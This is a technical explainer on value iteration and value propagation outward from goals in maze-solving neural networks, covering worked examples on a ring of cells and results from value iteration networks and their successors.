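# Value propagation outward from goals in maze-solving and value-iteration networks

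## Value iteration and how value spreads from a goal

Value propagation finds routes by spreading a number outward from the goal over a map. The number shrinks slightly with each step, so the numbers across the map show how far each place is from the goal and which way to go. The textbook version is value iteration, an algorithm from dynamic programming. Dynamic programming is a family of methods dating from the 1950s that solve long decision problems by building on the solutions of shorter ones. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) puts an approximate version of value iteration inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training. Other researchers have trained networks on mazes without building in such an algorithm, then looked for one in the trained networks.

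Measurements can mostly settle whether a value-like number spreads outward from the goal in these networks. Whether that would count as planning, or only as a fixed routine that takes the goal as one of its inputs, depends partly on how planning is defined. Both questions depend on what value iteration does, and the algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand.

### States, rewards and value

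The usual setting is the Markov decision process, described in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent (whatever chooses the actions) is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and lands in a new state. In a maze, the states are the open cells and the actions are moves to adjacent cells. The *transition model* gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In an ordinary maze, every move has one certain outcome. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

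The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixes how much less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

A reward that arrives on the $k$-th step is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total discounted reward an agent can obtain from that state by acting optimally.

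Discounting affects whether the values in a maze show the way to the exit. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets faster at escaping. Its total reward is 1 however long it wanders, so every cell with a path to the exit has the same value. With a discount factor below 1, values increase toward the exit. They also do so if the robot instead gets a reward of −1 per step, in which case each cell's value is the negative of its distance from the exit.

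The values of adjacent states constrain one another. The best total from here must equal the best available combination of an immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever that move leads:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

This is the Bellman equation for optimal values. A *Bellman backup* treats it as an instruction: take the current estimates, compute the right-hand side, and make the answer the new estimate for $s$. *Value iteration* repeats the backup over all states until the values stop changing. Writing $V_k$ for the estimates after $k$ passes, or *sweeps*, and $N(s)$ for the open cells next to $s$, the maze version is

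$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{s' \in N(s)} \bigl[R(s,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\bigr].$$

The output is a *value map*, an array with one value for every cell. Sutton and Barto's next chapter, *Dynamic Programming*, explains that the estimates converge to the true values from any initial numbers, and that in practice one stops when a whole sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.

To turn the value map into a route, the agent scores each available move by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next cell, then takes the move with the highest score. It only needs to look one step ahead because the neighbouring cells' values already include the long-range consequences.

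### A ring of eight cells

In this example, eight cells numbered 0 to 7 form a ring, so cell 7 is next to cell 0. The goal is cell 0 and the start is cell 3. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The episode ends at the goal, so the goal's value stays at 0. All other value estimates also begin at 0.

| Sweep | 0 (goal) | 1 | 2 | 3 (start) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
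|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, only cells 1 and 7 have a move that gives a reward, so each gets a value of 1. In the second, cells 2 and 6 get 0.9 times that value. The values keep spreading one cell per sweep from both sides until they reach cell 4 in the fourth sweep. A fifth sweep changes nothing. A cell $d$ moves from the goal ends up with a value of $0.9^{d-1}$.

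From the start, moving to cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and moving to cell 4 is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. The agent goes to cell 2, then 1, then 0.

Walling off cell 1 leaves only the long way round. When the algorithm runs again from zeros, cells 7, 6, 5 and 4 get the same values as before, the start falls to 0.6561, and cell 2, now a dead end, gets 0.59049. Cell 4 has a higher value than cell 2, at 0.729, so the agent leaves the start in the opposite direction from before.

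(Some authors pay the reward for being in the goal cell instead of for entering it. The goal then has the highest number on the map and every other value shrinks by a factor of 0.9, but the routes stay the same.)

The *front* is the boundary between the cells that the goal's signal has reached and those it hasn't. In the table it moves one cell per sweep in each direction, because the update for a cell uses only that cell's neighbours. The wall at cell 1 affects the start's value only by changing the values of the cells in between. A cell's value therefore settles after a number of sweeps equal to its distance from the goal, which for the start is three on the open ring and five with the wall. The start's *move* settles one sweep before its value, because the choice of move depends on the neighbours' values.

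Distance here is measured along open cells, so it can be much greater than the width of the map. Tamar and colleagues set the number of sweeps in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information could flow from the goal to every other cell. That is reasonable for a room with scattered obstacles, but a 16 × 16 grid folded into one winding corridor can have a route of more than 130 moves. With a discount of 0.9, the value at the far end would be below one millionth, and a network relying on these values would have to distinguish neighbouring cells that differ by only about a tenth of that. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, point out a related limit on speed. When each update covers a window three cells wide, the length of path that information can travel grows in proportion to the number of iterations, and a wider window speeds it up.

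The tidy one-cell-per-sweep picture has conditions, and they matter for anyone who hopes to recognise the process inside a network.

- All cells must update together, as they do when a convolutional layer computes the backup. *Decision Processes*, a textbook section on the subject, describes an asynchronous variant that updates states one at a time, in any order, in a single array. Visit the open ring in the order 1, 2, 3 and the start has its final 0.81 within one sweep.
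- Moves must have certain outcomes if a cell's first nonzero value is to be its last. Suppose each attempted move fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was. The front still advances one cell per sweep, but cell 1 goes from 0.9 to 0.981 to about 0.988 and keeps creeping towards 0.989 long after the front has passed.
- The estimates must begin at zero. If the old values are still in place when the wall goes up, there is no front. Instead the outdated high number drains out of the dead end: for two sweeps the start's neighbours tie at 0.729, and on the third cell 2 drops to 0.59049 and the route reverses.

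The goal affects the calculation only by setting where the reward comes in. If the reward moves from cell 0 to cell 5, the same rule, with the same neighbours and discount, produces a map that sends the agent from cell 3 to cell 4. Walls affect the calculation only by removing cells from the lists of neighbours. One small rule can therefore serve for every maze and every goal. This generality also leads to the suspicion that the rule is mere routing, because routers in computer networks run a close relative of it, distance-vector routing.

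The ring is also a *loop*, a closed route that gives two ways to reach the same place. A maze without loops has exactly one path between any two cells, so a solver can find it without using distance. For example, dead-end filling repeatedly closes any open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. This method would close nothing on the open ring.

### Three uses of the word "backward"

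People describe value iteration as working backward, and they describe two quite different things the same way.

Value spreads in the opposite direction to the agent's movement. The agent goes from cell 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, while value reaches cell 1 first, then 2, then 3. The update is called a "backup" because, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, it transfers value information back to a state from the states that can follow it.

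Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, compares the network's output with the wanted output, works from the last layer to the first to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. It isn't specific to goals or mazes, but it is easy to confuse with the spread of value because Tamar and colleagues trained their network by backpropagating through the sweeps. On the ring, if entering the goal gives a reward of $r$, the start at cell 3 has a value of $0.81r$. When the training error concerns that value, the error signal runs from cell 3 through cells 2 and 1 to the reward at cell 0, where it arrives multiplied by 0.81. Value spreads across the map in the opposite direction, from the goal to the start. It also spreads every time the network runs, including after training, when backpropagation has stopped.

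Reasoning from the goal to the start is a search that begins at the goal, finds the cells that lead into it, then finds the cells that lead into those, and can stop when it reaches the start. It doesn't need discounted values. On a tree, where every node but the root has exactly one parent, the search may only have to follow parents from the goal up to the root. Value iteration doesn't use the start, so its finished map works for an agent in any cell.

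A flood can run just as well from the start. Counting outward from cell 3 gives every cell's distance from the start, and tracing back from any goal then recovers a route to it. So to show that a signal spreading step by step through a maze solver is value propagating from the goal, one also has to check that the signal began at the goal.

### Distance maps and shortest paths

When every move has the same cost, the value map holds the same information as a map of distances to the goal. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) describes the basic way to compute those distances. The algorithm labels the goal 0, every cell that can reach it in one move 1, and every unlabelled neighbour of those 2, continuing until every reachable cell has a label. Cells that the wave never reaches get infinity. This is breadth-first search from the goal, and a label never changes once assigned. On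 the open ring, the start gets the label 3 and has a value of $0.9^{3-1} = 0.81$. Taking logarithms turns multiplying by 0.9 into adding a constant, so either map can be computed from the other and both give the same routes.

The wavefront method handles each reachable cell once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of reachable cells. Value iteration recomputes every cell in every sweep. On the open ring, it takes 28 backups over four sweeps to settle seven cells. This is wasteful on an ordinary computer but suits a neural network rather well, because the network's layers already apply one operation everywhere at once.

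Breadth-first labelling fails when moves differ in cost, and here the closer relative is the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Bellman's *On a routing problem* (1956) considers $N$ cities with a road between every two, where travel times do not simply follow distance because roads and traffic vary. The method finds the quickest route by repeated updates, and the number of updates has a limit known in advance. In modern form, each place's estimated time to the destination becomes the smallest available sum of a road's travel time and the estimate at its far end:

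$$D_{k+1}(s) = \min_{s'} \bigl[c(s,s') + D_k(s')\bigr],$$

with $D = 0$ at the destination and infinity elsewhere at the outset. Set the reward to minus the travel time and $\gamma$ to 1, and this is value iteration with the signs flipped. A best route never visits the same place twice, so $N-1$ rounds are enough.

The ring shows why the extra rounds matter. If the link between cells 1 and 0 takes 10 minutes and every other link takes 1 minute, the first round gives cell 1 an estimate of 10 minutes. The long way round takes only 7 minutes, but cell 1 doesn't get that estimate until the seventh round, which is the limit for eight cells. A breadth-first front would have passed cell 1 at the first step and never returned. The first value to reach a cell may therefore be wrong, and in simple mazes it is correct only because every step takes the same time.

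### Looking inside a trained network

A program for value iteration stores the value map in a named array. In a trained network, whatever plays that role is somewhere among the *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute on a given input. Researchers commonly use three methods to look for it. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as each cell's distance from the goal, from the activations. If it succeeds on new mazes, the quantity is present, but the network may not use it. *Ablation* removes or zeroes part of the activations to see what changes in the output. This is a crude test of use, because the network may fail simply because its later layers never received such activations in training. *Activation patching* replaces part of the activations with those from another run, or with noise, and allows more specific predictions. For example, if we run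 value iteration on the open and walled rings, then copy the walled run's final number for cell 2, 0.59049, over the open run's 0.9, the start's neighbour on the other side, cell 4, has the higher value at 0.729. The move from the start should therefore switch from cell 2 to cell 4, although cell 1 is still open. If the same swap in a network leaves the move unchanged, the number at cell 2 probably did not decide it. A patch made partway through the sweeps may also have no lasting effect, because the next sweep recomputes cell 2 from its neighbours and restores the old value.

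## The original value iteration network

The value iteration network (VIN) of Tamar and colleagues has an array reserved for a value map, whereas finding anything like one in other trained networks usually takes probing and patching. The layers around the array are arranged in the form of a Bellman backup, and training determines the numbers in the array. This makes the VIN a convenient case for studying how much of the spread of value comes from design and how much from learning.

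### From a map to a move

The network receives a grid of open cells and obstacles as two images, each the size of the grid. One image has a 1 at every obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and the other has a single 1 at the goal. The network also receives the agent's coordinates, which it uses only in its last step.

A small convolutional network, $f_R$, first turns the two images into a *reward map* with one number per cell:

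$$\bar R = f_R(\text{obstacles}, \text{goal}).$$

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, across an image and, at each position, outputs the weighted sum of the numbers under the kernel. Here $f_R$ has two such layers with 3 × 3 kernels, so a cell's reward depends only on the 5 × 5 block of map around it. The bar marks a quantity inside the network, which may differ from its counterpart in the real maze.

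Another convolution combines the reward map with the current value map $\bar V_k$, which starts as all zeros. It produces several output images, or *channels*, one for each of the network's internal actions:

$$\bar Q_a(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} \bigl[ W^R_a(u,v)\,\bar R(i+u,j+v) + W^V_a(u,v)\,\bar V_k(i+u,j+v) \bigr].$$

The offsets $u$ and $v$ run over −1, 0 and 1, so the sum covers cell $(i,j)$ and its eight neighbours. Each action $a$ has one kernel for rewards, $W^R_a$, and one for values, $W^V_a$. The result stands in for an *action value*, the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The new value of each cell is its highest action value:

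$$\bar V_{k+1}(i,j) = \max_a \bar Q_a(i,j).$$

The network feeds this map back into the convolution and repeats the two operations $K$ times with the same weights.

Then comes what Tamar and colleagues call attention, a step that selects which numbers the later layers receive. In the grid world, it takes the action values at the agent's cell, $(i_s,j_s)$, and discards the rest. A final layer turns them into a probability for each real move $b$:

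$$\pi(b) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_a W^{\text{out}}_{b,a}\,\bar Q_a(i_s,j_s)\Bigr).$$

Since the agent's position enters only here, the repeated part of the network produces the same value map wherever the agent stands. Tamar and colleagues therefore save time by computing the map once for all training examples that share a maze and a goal. A signal spreading through the value map also can't have started at the agent, because the repeated layers don't receive the agent's position. Anything in the map that depends on the goal must have spread outward from the goal's single 1 through local operations, though whether it behaves like value depends on the weights.

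### Matching the network to the Bellman backup

Setting the weights by hand shows the correspondence. For a channel meaning "move north", put 1 in the top-centre position of $W^R$, 0.9 in the top-centre position of $W^V$, and zeros everywhere else. The convolution then gives

$$\bar Q_{\text{north}}(i,j) = \bar R(\text{cell to the north}) + 0.9\,\bar V_k(\text{cell to the north}),$$

which is the score of that move under value iteration with a discount of 0.9. With one such channel per direction, the maximum over channels completes the backup.

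The match isn't perfect, because every cell uses the same kernels. They can't make a move possible in one place and impossible in another, or make the episode end at the goal. Suppose the reward map has a 1 at the goal and 0 at every other open cell. The goal's value should stay at 0, but in this network it rises, as if the agent could step off the goal and back on to collect the reward again. A cell next to the goal gets a value of 1 in the first iteration, 1.81 in the third, and eventually about 5.26. Once the values settle, they still fall by a tenth with each step away from the goal, so the route doesn't change, but a cell's first nonzero value is no longer its final one.

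Walls cause more trouble because the network updates wall cells like any others, so value can flow through them. Only a negative number in the reward map can discourage the agent from following that value into a wall. For example, a single wall cell might separate a cell from the goal, while the open route takes four moves. If the penalty for entering the wall is 0.5, then in the fourth iteration moving into the wall scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.81, or about 1.13, which is higher than the 0.73 for the first step of the open route. A penalty of 10 removes the problem.

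Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, list several ways the VIN departs from value iteration on a grid. It takes the maximum over both legal and illegal moves, assigns rewards to cells rather than moves, and has to represent obstacles as penalties. It also has separate kernels for rewards and values, so the two can propagate differently, whereas value iteration uses one set of transition probabilities for both. The learned penalties are not always large enough. In a VIN that Ishida and Henriques trained on mazes, the valid moves did not score higher than all the collisions in 24.6% of states.

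### What the designers fixed and what training sets

| Part of value iteration | Counterpart in the grid-world VIN | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of states | A grid the size of the map | Design |
| Reward $R$ | Reward map $\bar R$, weighted by $W^R$ | Training |
| Discounted transition probabilities $\gamma P$ | Kernels $W^V$ | Training, within a 3 × 3 window shared by all cells |
| Sum over next states | Sum over the nine cells under the kernel | Design |
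| Maximum over actions | Maximum over channels | Design |
| Repeated sweeps | $K$ passes through the same layers | Design |
| Choice of move | Action values at the agent's cell, weighted by $W^{\text{out}}$ | Design fixes the cell, training sets the weights |

Most of the learned weights are in the reward function. With the sizes that Tamar and colleagues chose, $f_R$ has 4,050 weights, the kernels that imitate value iteration have only 180, and the final layer has 80, not counting biases.

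Training can shape that part in many ways. Tamar and colleagues used 10 channels, although the agent had only eight moves, because they found that extra channels improved learning. A channel therefore need not stand for a direction, and the final layer can mix channels in any proportion. The grid-world network has no separate discount factor because the kernels absorb it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the kernel weights also need not be probabilities or sum to one. They add that the original framework allowed the kernels to depend on the map, but that the implementation used the same learned kernels for every map.

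The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes the VIN as a learned model inside a specified planning procedure. It calls the model *value-equivalent*, meaning that the model must lead to useful values but need not predict what the agent will observe next. That description seems right, and it explains why the network can work with a grid that leaves out so much. A reviewer of Tamar and colleagues' 2016 NIPS submission observed that a full state of this task includes both the agent's position and the arrangement of obstacles. The VIN's internal states are only positions, and the reviewer suspected that this simplification was important to its success.

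### Why the number of iterations grows with the map

Tamar and colleagues point out that with fewer iterations than steps to the goal, the prediction at the agent's cell cannot depend on the goal's location. The reward function eases this limit a little. Its 5 × 5 window lets the goal change rewards up to two cells away, so after $K$ iterations the goal can influence cells at most $K+2$ away. A reward function with a wider view could extend this distance, but one made of a few local layers cannot remove the need for iterations.

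In "Value Iteration Networks", Tamar et al. used 10 iterations for 8 × 8 maps, 20 for 16 × 16 and 36 for 28 × 28. These numbers exceed the widths of the maps, which leaves some room for detours around obstacles. They also wanted to keep the network small, since each iteration adds a layer that the training error must pass back through.

Lee and colleagues later varied $K$, training separate VINs on 15 × 15 mazes in which the agent could move in four directions. With 3 × 3 kernels and five iterations, the network gave a shortest route from 55.6% of cells. This share rose to 79.0% with ten iterations, 91.3% with fifteen and 93.4% with twenty, then fell to 71.2% with thirty. Extra iterations don't make ordinary value iteration less accurate, so the share presumably fell because the deeper network was harder to train. Lee and colleagues found such training unstable and sensitive to the network's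 random starting weights.

Tamar and colleagues proposed a *hierarchical* VIN as a partial remedy for long distances. It halves the map's width and height, runs value iteration on the small version, then enlarges the resulting value map and feeds it as an extra input to an ordinary VIN. Each step on the small map covers two cells of the original, so value crosses the map in about half the iterations. On 28 × 28 maps, the hierarchical network used 16 iterations and reached the goal in 98.1% of trials, compared with 97% for the ordinary network with 36 iterations. It did very slightly worse on the two smaller map sizes.

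### The grid-world experiments

For each map size, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 maps with randomly placed obstacles. An ordinary planning algorithm computed seven shortest paths per map, each between a random start and goal. The training label for each cell along a path was the path's next move, in one of eight directions. Training adjusted all the weights together to make the labelled moves more probable. This is *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's choices. The data contained no rewards, values or transition probabilities.

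Two convolutional networks served as comparisons. The first, labelled CNN (convolutional neural network) below, has five convolutional layers and follows the design of DQN, a network known for learning to play Atari games. It receives the agent's position as a third image. The second, a fully convolutional network (FCN), has first-layer filters large enough to span the whole map, so information from the goal can reach every cell in one step. For a 28 × 28 map, that layer alone has about 900,000 weights.

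The test used maps not in the training set. *Prediction loss* is the fraction of moves that differ from the planner's. *Success rate* is the fraction of trials in which the agent, following the network's moves from the start, reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Map | VIN: loss | VIN: success | CNN: loss | CNN: success | FCN: loss | FCN: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 97.9% | 0.01 | 97.3% |
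| 16 × 16 | 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.10 | 87.6% | 0.07 | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 0.11 | 97% | 0.13 | 74.2% | 0.09 | 76.6% |

All three networks do well on small maps, but the gap in their success rates widens as the maps grow. In the bottom row, the FCN agreed with the planner slightly more often than the VIN did, yet it failed to reach the goal about eight times as often.

This is partly because prediction loss counts harmless disagreements. With eight directions and scattered obstacles, two cells often have several equally short paths between them, and choosing a different one from the planner counts as an error. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the VIN's structure concentrates its errors in places that matter less, while the other networks learn the easily predicted moves but fail at the harder ones. The location of errors can matter more than their number because a single collision makes a trial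 fail.

The size of the VIN's advantage depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In an earlier version of the paper, the convolutional baseline was a shallower network that passed its output to a fully connected layer, and it succeeded on only 19.3% of 16 × 16 maps. The deeper CNN succeeded on 87.6% of maps that size.

Tamar and colleagues also trained VINs by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error instead of copying an expert. The agent could move in four directions and received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. Training began with goals one step away and gradually moved them further off. On unseen 8 × 8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 90.9% of trials and a convolutional network in 86.9%. On 16 × 16 maps, the VIN succeeded in 82.5% of trials and the convolutional network in 33.1%, even though the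 convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

### Mars, moving particles and web pages

In the other experiments, the grid or the moves were less clearly defined, so the designers had to decide again what to build into the network.

The Mars experiment replaced the obstacle image with an overhead photograph of terrain, divided into a 16 × 16 grid. A cell counted as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more, but the network received neither elevation data nor obstacle labels. It had to learn which cells to penalise from the shortest paths alone. It succeeded on 84.8% of unseen terrain patches. Tamar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true obstacle labels and gave its output to an exact planner, which succeeded on 90.3%. The two results are close, which is good evidence that training can shape the reward function through the repeated layers, even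 when the input is a raw photograph.

The continuous control task was to push a particle past obstacles to a goal. The VIN planned on a coarse 16 × 16 grid and passed a 5 × 5 patch of values around the particle to another network, which chose the forces. On unseen maps, the particle ended closer to the goal on average than with a convolutional policy. Because there were few training maps, Tamar and colleagues started the kernels at hand-set values like those described above. Any resemblance between the trained kernels in this experiment and discounted moves may be due to those starting values.

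The web-navigation task, WebNav, has no grid. The agent starts on one page and must click through to another, guided by sentences taken from the target page. The VIN ran four iterations over the link graph of a smaller website, with transitions fixed to the actual links rather than learned, and its output was added to that of an existing network. On the full Wikipedia, the combined network's first choice of link was wrong 50.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the existing network alone. It followed the whole shortest path in 30.4% of trials, up from 27.8%. But with four guesses per page, its error was higher, at 26.1% compared with 24.4%. These results are much weaker support than those from the grid world.

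### The claim that the network "learns to plan"

Tamar and colleagues contrast the VIN with *reactive* policies, networks that choose an action from an observation without explicit planning. They argue that a reactive policy can solve its training maps without learning the purpose behind the moves, while a VIN learns to plan and so can handle new maps.

"Value Iteration Networks" acknowledges in a footnote that a reactive policy could in principle learn the best action for each task, given a flexible enough network and training data that covered every configuration. That would be impractical, and the VIN's built-in structure reduces the amount of data needed. On this account, good performance on new maps is evidence of a suitable structure, but it can't by itself show which computation produced the moves.

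"Value Iteration Networks" also reports an experiment that *untied* the weights of the VIN for 16 × 16 maps, giving each iteration its own kernels. The untied network can still do everything the original can, by learning the same kernels for every iteration, but it has more parameters to learn. Untying the weights lowered success from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data, and from 99.3% to 95.6% with all of it, although the prediction loss with all the data was the same. So reusing the weights helps, and it helps more when data are scarce. But the untied network still comfortably beat the CNN's 87.6%. Much of the VIN's advantage over the CNN may therefore come from having many local layers with a maximum in each, rather than from repeating one rule.

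Two conference reviewers questioned the claim by Tamar and colleagues that their network learns to plan. One objected to the word "learns", because the planning process is fixed and the network learns only the model parameters that make it useful. This reviewer wrote that "learns to plan" almost implies that the network has to discover value iteration. The other doubted that the paper had shown planning at all and called it a conjecture, since the better scores might come from an ordinary deep network that happened to have a helpful architecture. That reviewer asked for pictures of what the network computed, and raised the paper's ratings after the authors replied.

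The objection to "learns" looks right for the grid-world VIN. The architecture fixes the sweeps, the maximum and the locality, so training cannot remove them. Training has to find a reward map and a set of kernels that make these operations useful. Whether the operations count as "planning" is a separate question. Resolving the doubt about what the trained network computes requires evidence from inside it.

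### What the learned maps show

In an appendix, Tamar and colleagues show the learned reward map and the resulting value map for a sample grid world. The rewards are very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. A person would choose similar rewards to make value iteration find shortest paths, but the network learned them from examples of moves alone. The values increase toward the goal, and following them upward leads around the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a useful planning computation.

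This is persuasive for the reward function, because training would be unlikely to produce such a sensible reward map if the later layers did not use it as a reward. The value map is also what one would expect if value had spread from the goal, but it shows only the end of the process. Maps from successive iterations would be needed to see a front move.

The pictures leave out the kernels, so they don't show whether each channel corresponds to a move or whether the weights resemble discounted transition probabilities. Tamar and colleagues emphasise that the weights can differ greatly from the true transitions as long as the predicted actions are correct.

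The scale of a VIN's values is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward in $\bar R$ doubles every value and action value in the network, because the convolution is linear and the maximum scales with its inputs. Halving the weights in the final layer then leaves the probability of every move unchanged. Two VINs can therefore behave identically while one has values twice as large as the other's, so any comparison of a VIN's values with the true discounted rewards must allow for scale.

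A sensible-looking value map also does not show how much the network relies on it to choose a move. The final layer receives ten action values and can recombine them, perhaps correcting errors. A third reviewer proposed ignoring the final layer, moving greedily on the planning component's values, and seeing how close the resulting route comes to the best one.

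## Later value iteration networks: changing the update and adding depth

The VIN's update resembles a Bellman backup but applies the same weights in every cell, so a wall can discourage the agent only through a penalty. Some later designers let the update depend on the cell, which brought it closer to the true backup. Lee and colleagues instead dropped the maximum, which took their update further from it. In all of these networks, longer paths need more iterations, which makes training harder.

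### Letting walls stop the signal

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues explain in *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) why wall penalties fail on larger maps. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and entering a wall adds a penalty of 1. Going through the wall then scores better than going round it whenever the detour adds more than 100 steps. A network can do well on small maps, where detours are short, without learning a larger penalty, so the error appears only on larger maps.

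Their Value Propagation module (VProp) computes three numbers for each cell from the map: a reward for entering, $r^{\text{in}}$, a cost for leaving, $r^{\text{out}}$, and a propagation factor, $p$. All three lie between 0 and 1. The update for cell $s$ is

$$v_k(s) = \max\Bigl(v_{k-1}(s),\ \max_{s' \in N(s)} \bigl[p(s)\,v_{k-1}(s') + r^{\text{in}}(s') - r^{\text{out}}(s)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The neighbours' values affect the cell strongly when the factor is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. If $r^{\text{in}}$ equals $r^{\text{out}}$ at the goal, an agent gains nothing by staying there, which the VIN's shared kernels could not express. The repeated update has no weights of its own.

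VProp can still learn to represent a wall by a high leaving cost instead of a low propagation factor, and then it has the same trouble on large maps. Nardelli and colleagues therefore designed a second version, MVProp, that propagates only positive rewards:

$$v_0(s) = r(s), \qquad v_k(s) = \max\Bigl(v_{k-1}(s),\ \max_{s' \in N(s)} \bigl[r(s) + p(s)\,(v_{k-1}(s') - r(s))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

On the ring of eight cells, let $r$ be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be 0.9. The goal stays at 1, cell 1 gets 0.9, and the start gets 0.729 in the third iteration. If cell 1 becomes a wall with $p = 0$, its value stays at 0 and the start gets about 0.59 from the other side of the ring. These values are 0.9 times the earlier ones for the ring because the reward is for being at the goal.

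MVProp's front is about as clean as a trained network's could be, because values never fall and, if every open cell has the same propagation factor, a cell's first nonzero value is its last. Nardelli and colleagues trained both VProp and MVProp by reinforcement learning and report that the modules could navigate much larger maps than those used in training. But MVProp's design leaves the network almost nothing to learn except which cells are goals and which are walls. Its success is therefore evidence that value propagation works well when it is built in, but not that networks tend to learn it on their own.

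Ishida and Henriques traced the VIN's collisions to a closely related fault, in which value leaks through walls because the maximum includes illegal moves. The leak also creates false peaks. A cell beside a wall can pick up a high value from the other side and end up with a higher value than any cell the agent could move to next. In their maze experiment, the VIN's agent often moved to such a peak and stayed there.

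Their corrected network, CALVIN, splits the transition model in two. A motion model, $\hat P(s'-s \mid a)$, describes how far each action moves the agent and is the same everywhere. A second function, $\hat A(s,a)$, uses the map to predict whether the action is available in that cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unavailable action leads to a failure state with reward $R_F$. For ordinary moves, the score becomes

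$$Q(s,a) = \bigl(1-\hat A(s,a)\bigr) R_F + \hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s \mid a)\bigl[\hat R(a, s'-s) + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

With $\hat A = 1$ this is an ordinary Bellman backup. With $\hat A = 0$ the score is $R_F$, no matter how high the value behind the wall is. In the earlier example of a single wall cell near the goal, with $R_F = -0.5$, walking into the wall scores −0.5 instead of 1.13, so the agent takes the open route. CALVIN also has a "done" action that ends the episode. The backup for that action includes no future value, so the agent can't collect the goal's reward twice.

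Ishida and Henriques found that $\hat A$ did not train well from errors in the final moves alone. They added a training term that pushes it towards the expert's choices, and another that fits the motion model to the expert's displacements. They used the same training data as a VIN, with no obstacle labels. The share of states in which some collision scored at least as high as a valid move fell from 24.6% to 1.6%. The remaining errors presumably arise because availability is a learned prediction.

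### Replacing the maximum

Lee and colleagues asked whether the VIN needed its value-iteration structure. They pointed out that the VIN is already a recurrent convolutional network, which repeatedly updates a stored state at every position on a grid. The VIN stores a single number per cell and, unusually, updates it by taking a maximum over channels. Recurrent networks with such simple updates are known to be hard to train, so Lee and colleagues replaced the maximum with a long short-term memory unit (LSTM), a standard component that had long eased this problem.

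An LSTM keeps a list of numbers and updates it through *gates*, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content to keep, how much new content to add and how much to output. In the Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN), each cell has its own LSTM state. At every iteration, a convolution gathers the neighbouring states and the LSTM combines the result with the cell's current state.

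Lee and colleagues compared the two networks on 15 × 15 mazes, giving the VIN more channels so that both had a similar number of weights. The table shows the percentage of cells from which each network gave a shortest route when the agent could move in four directions.

| Iterations | VIN, 3 × 3 window | VIN, 11 × 11 window | GPPN, 3 × 3 window | GPPN, 11 × 11 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 93.0 |
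| 10 | 79.0 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 97.7 |
| 20 | 93.4 | 85.5 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| 30 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

The GPPN performs best in every comparison here, but with a small window and five iterations it still fails from a third of the cells, because gates don't remove the limit on how far information can travel. A window 11 cells wide raises that limit to five cells per iteration, and the GPPN then does about as well in five iterations as the best VIN. The VIN benefits much less from a wide window, possibly because an 11 × 11 block can contain many walls, and a weighted sum followed by a maximum is a poor way to work out which of them block the route.

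The GPPN didn't always do better. When the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction, the VIN with a small window and five iterations gave shortest routes from 74.8% of states, compared with 62.4% for the GPPN. With the best settings for each, the GPPN was slightly ahead, at 99.3% to 98.4%.

The results with less training data are stronger evidence against the VIN. With 10,000 training mazes and four directions of movement, the GPPN scored 97.8% and the VIN 90.3%, a wider gap than with 25,000 mazes. A built-in algorithm should help most when examples are scarce, so the gap should have narrowed. Lee and colleagues concluded that the VIN's structure might not help generalisation, or that the difficulty of training it might hide any benefit.

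Later work better supports the second explanation. Ishida and Henriques showed that the VIN's update was a faulty version of value iteration, and networks with a corrected update have since far outperformed the GPPN on long paths. So the comparison counts against the VIN's particular update more than against value iteration as a design.

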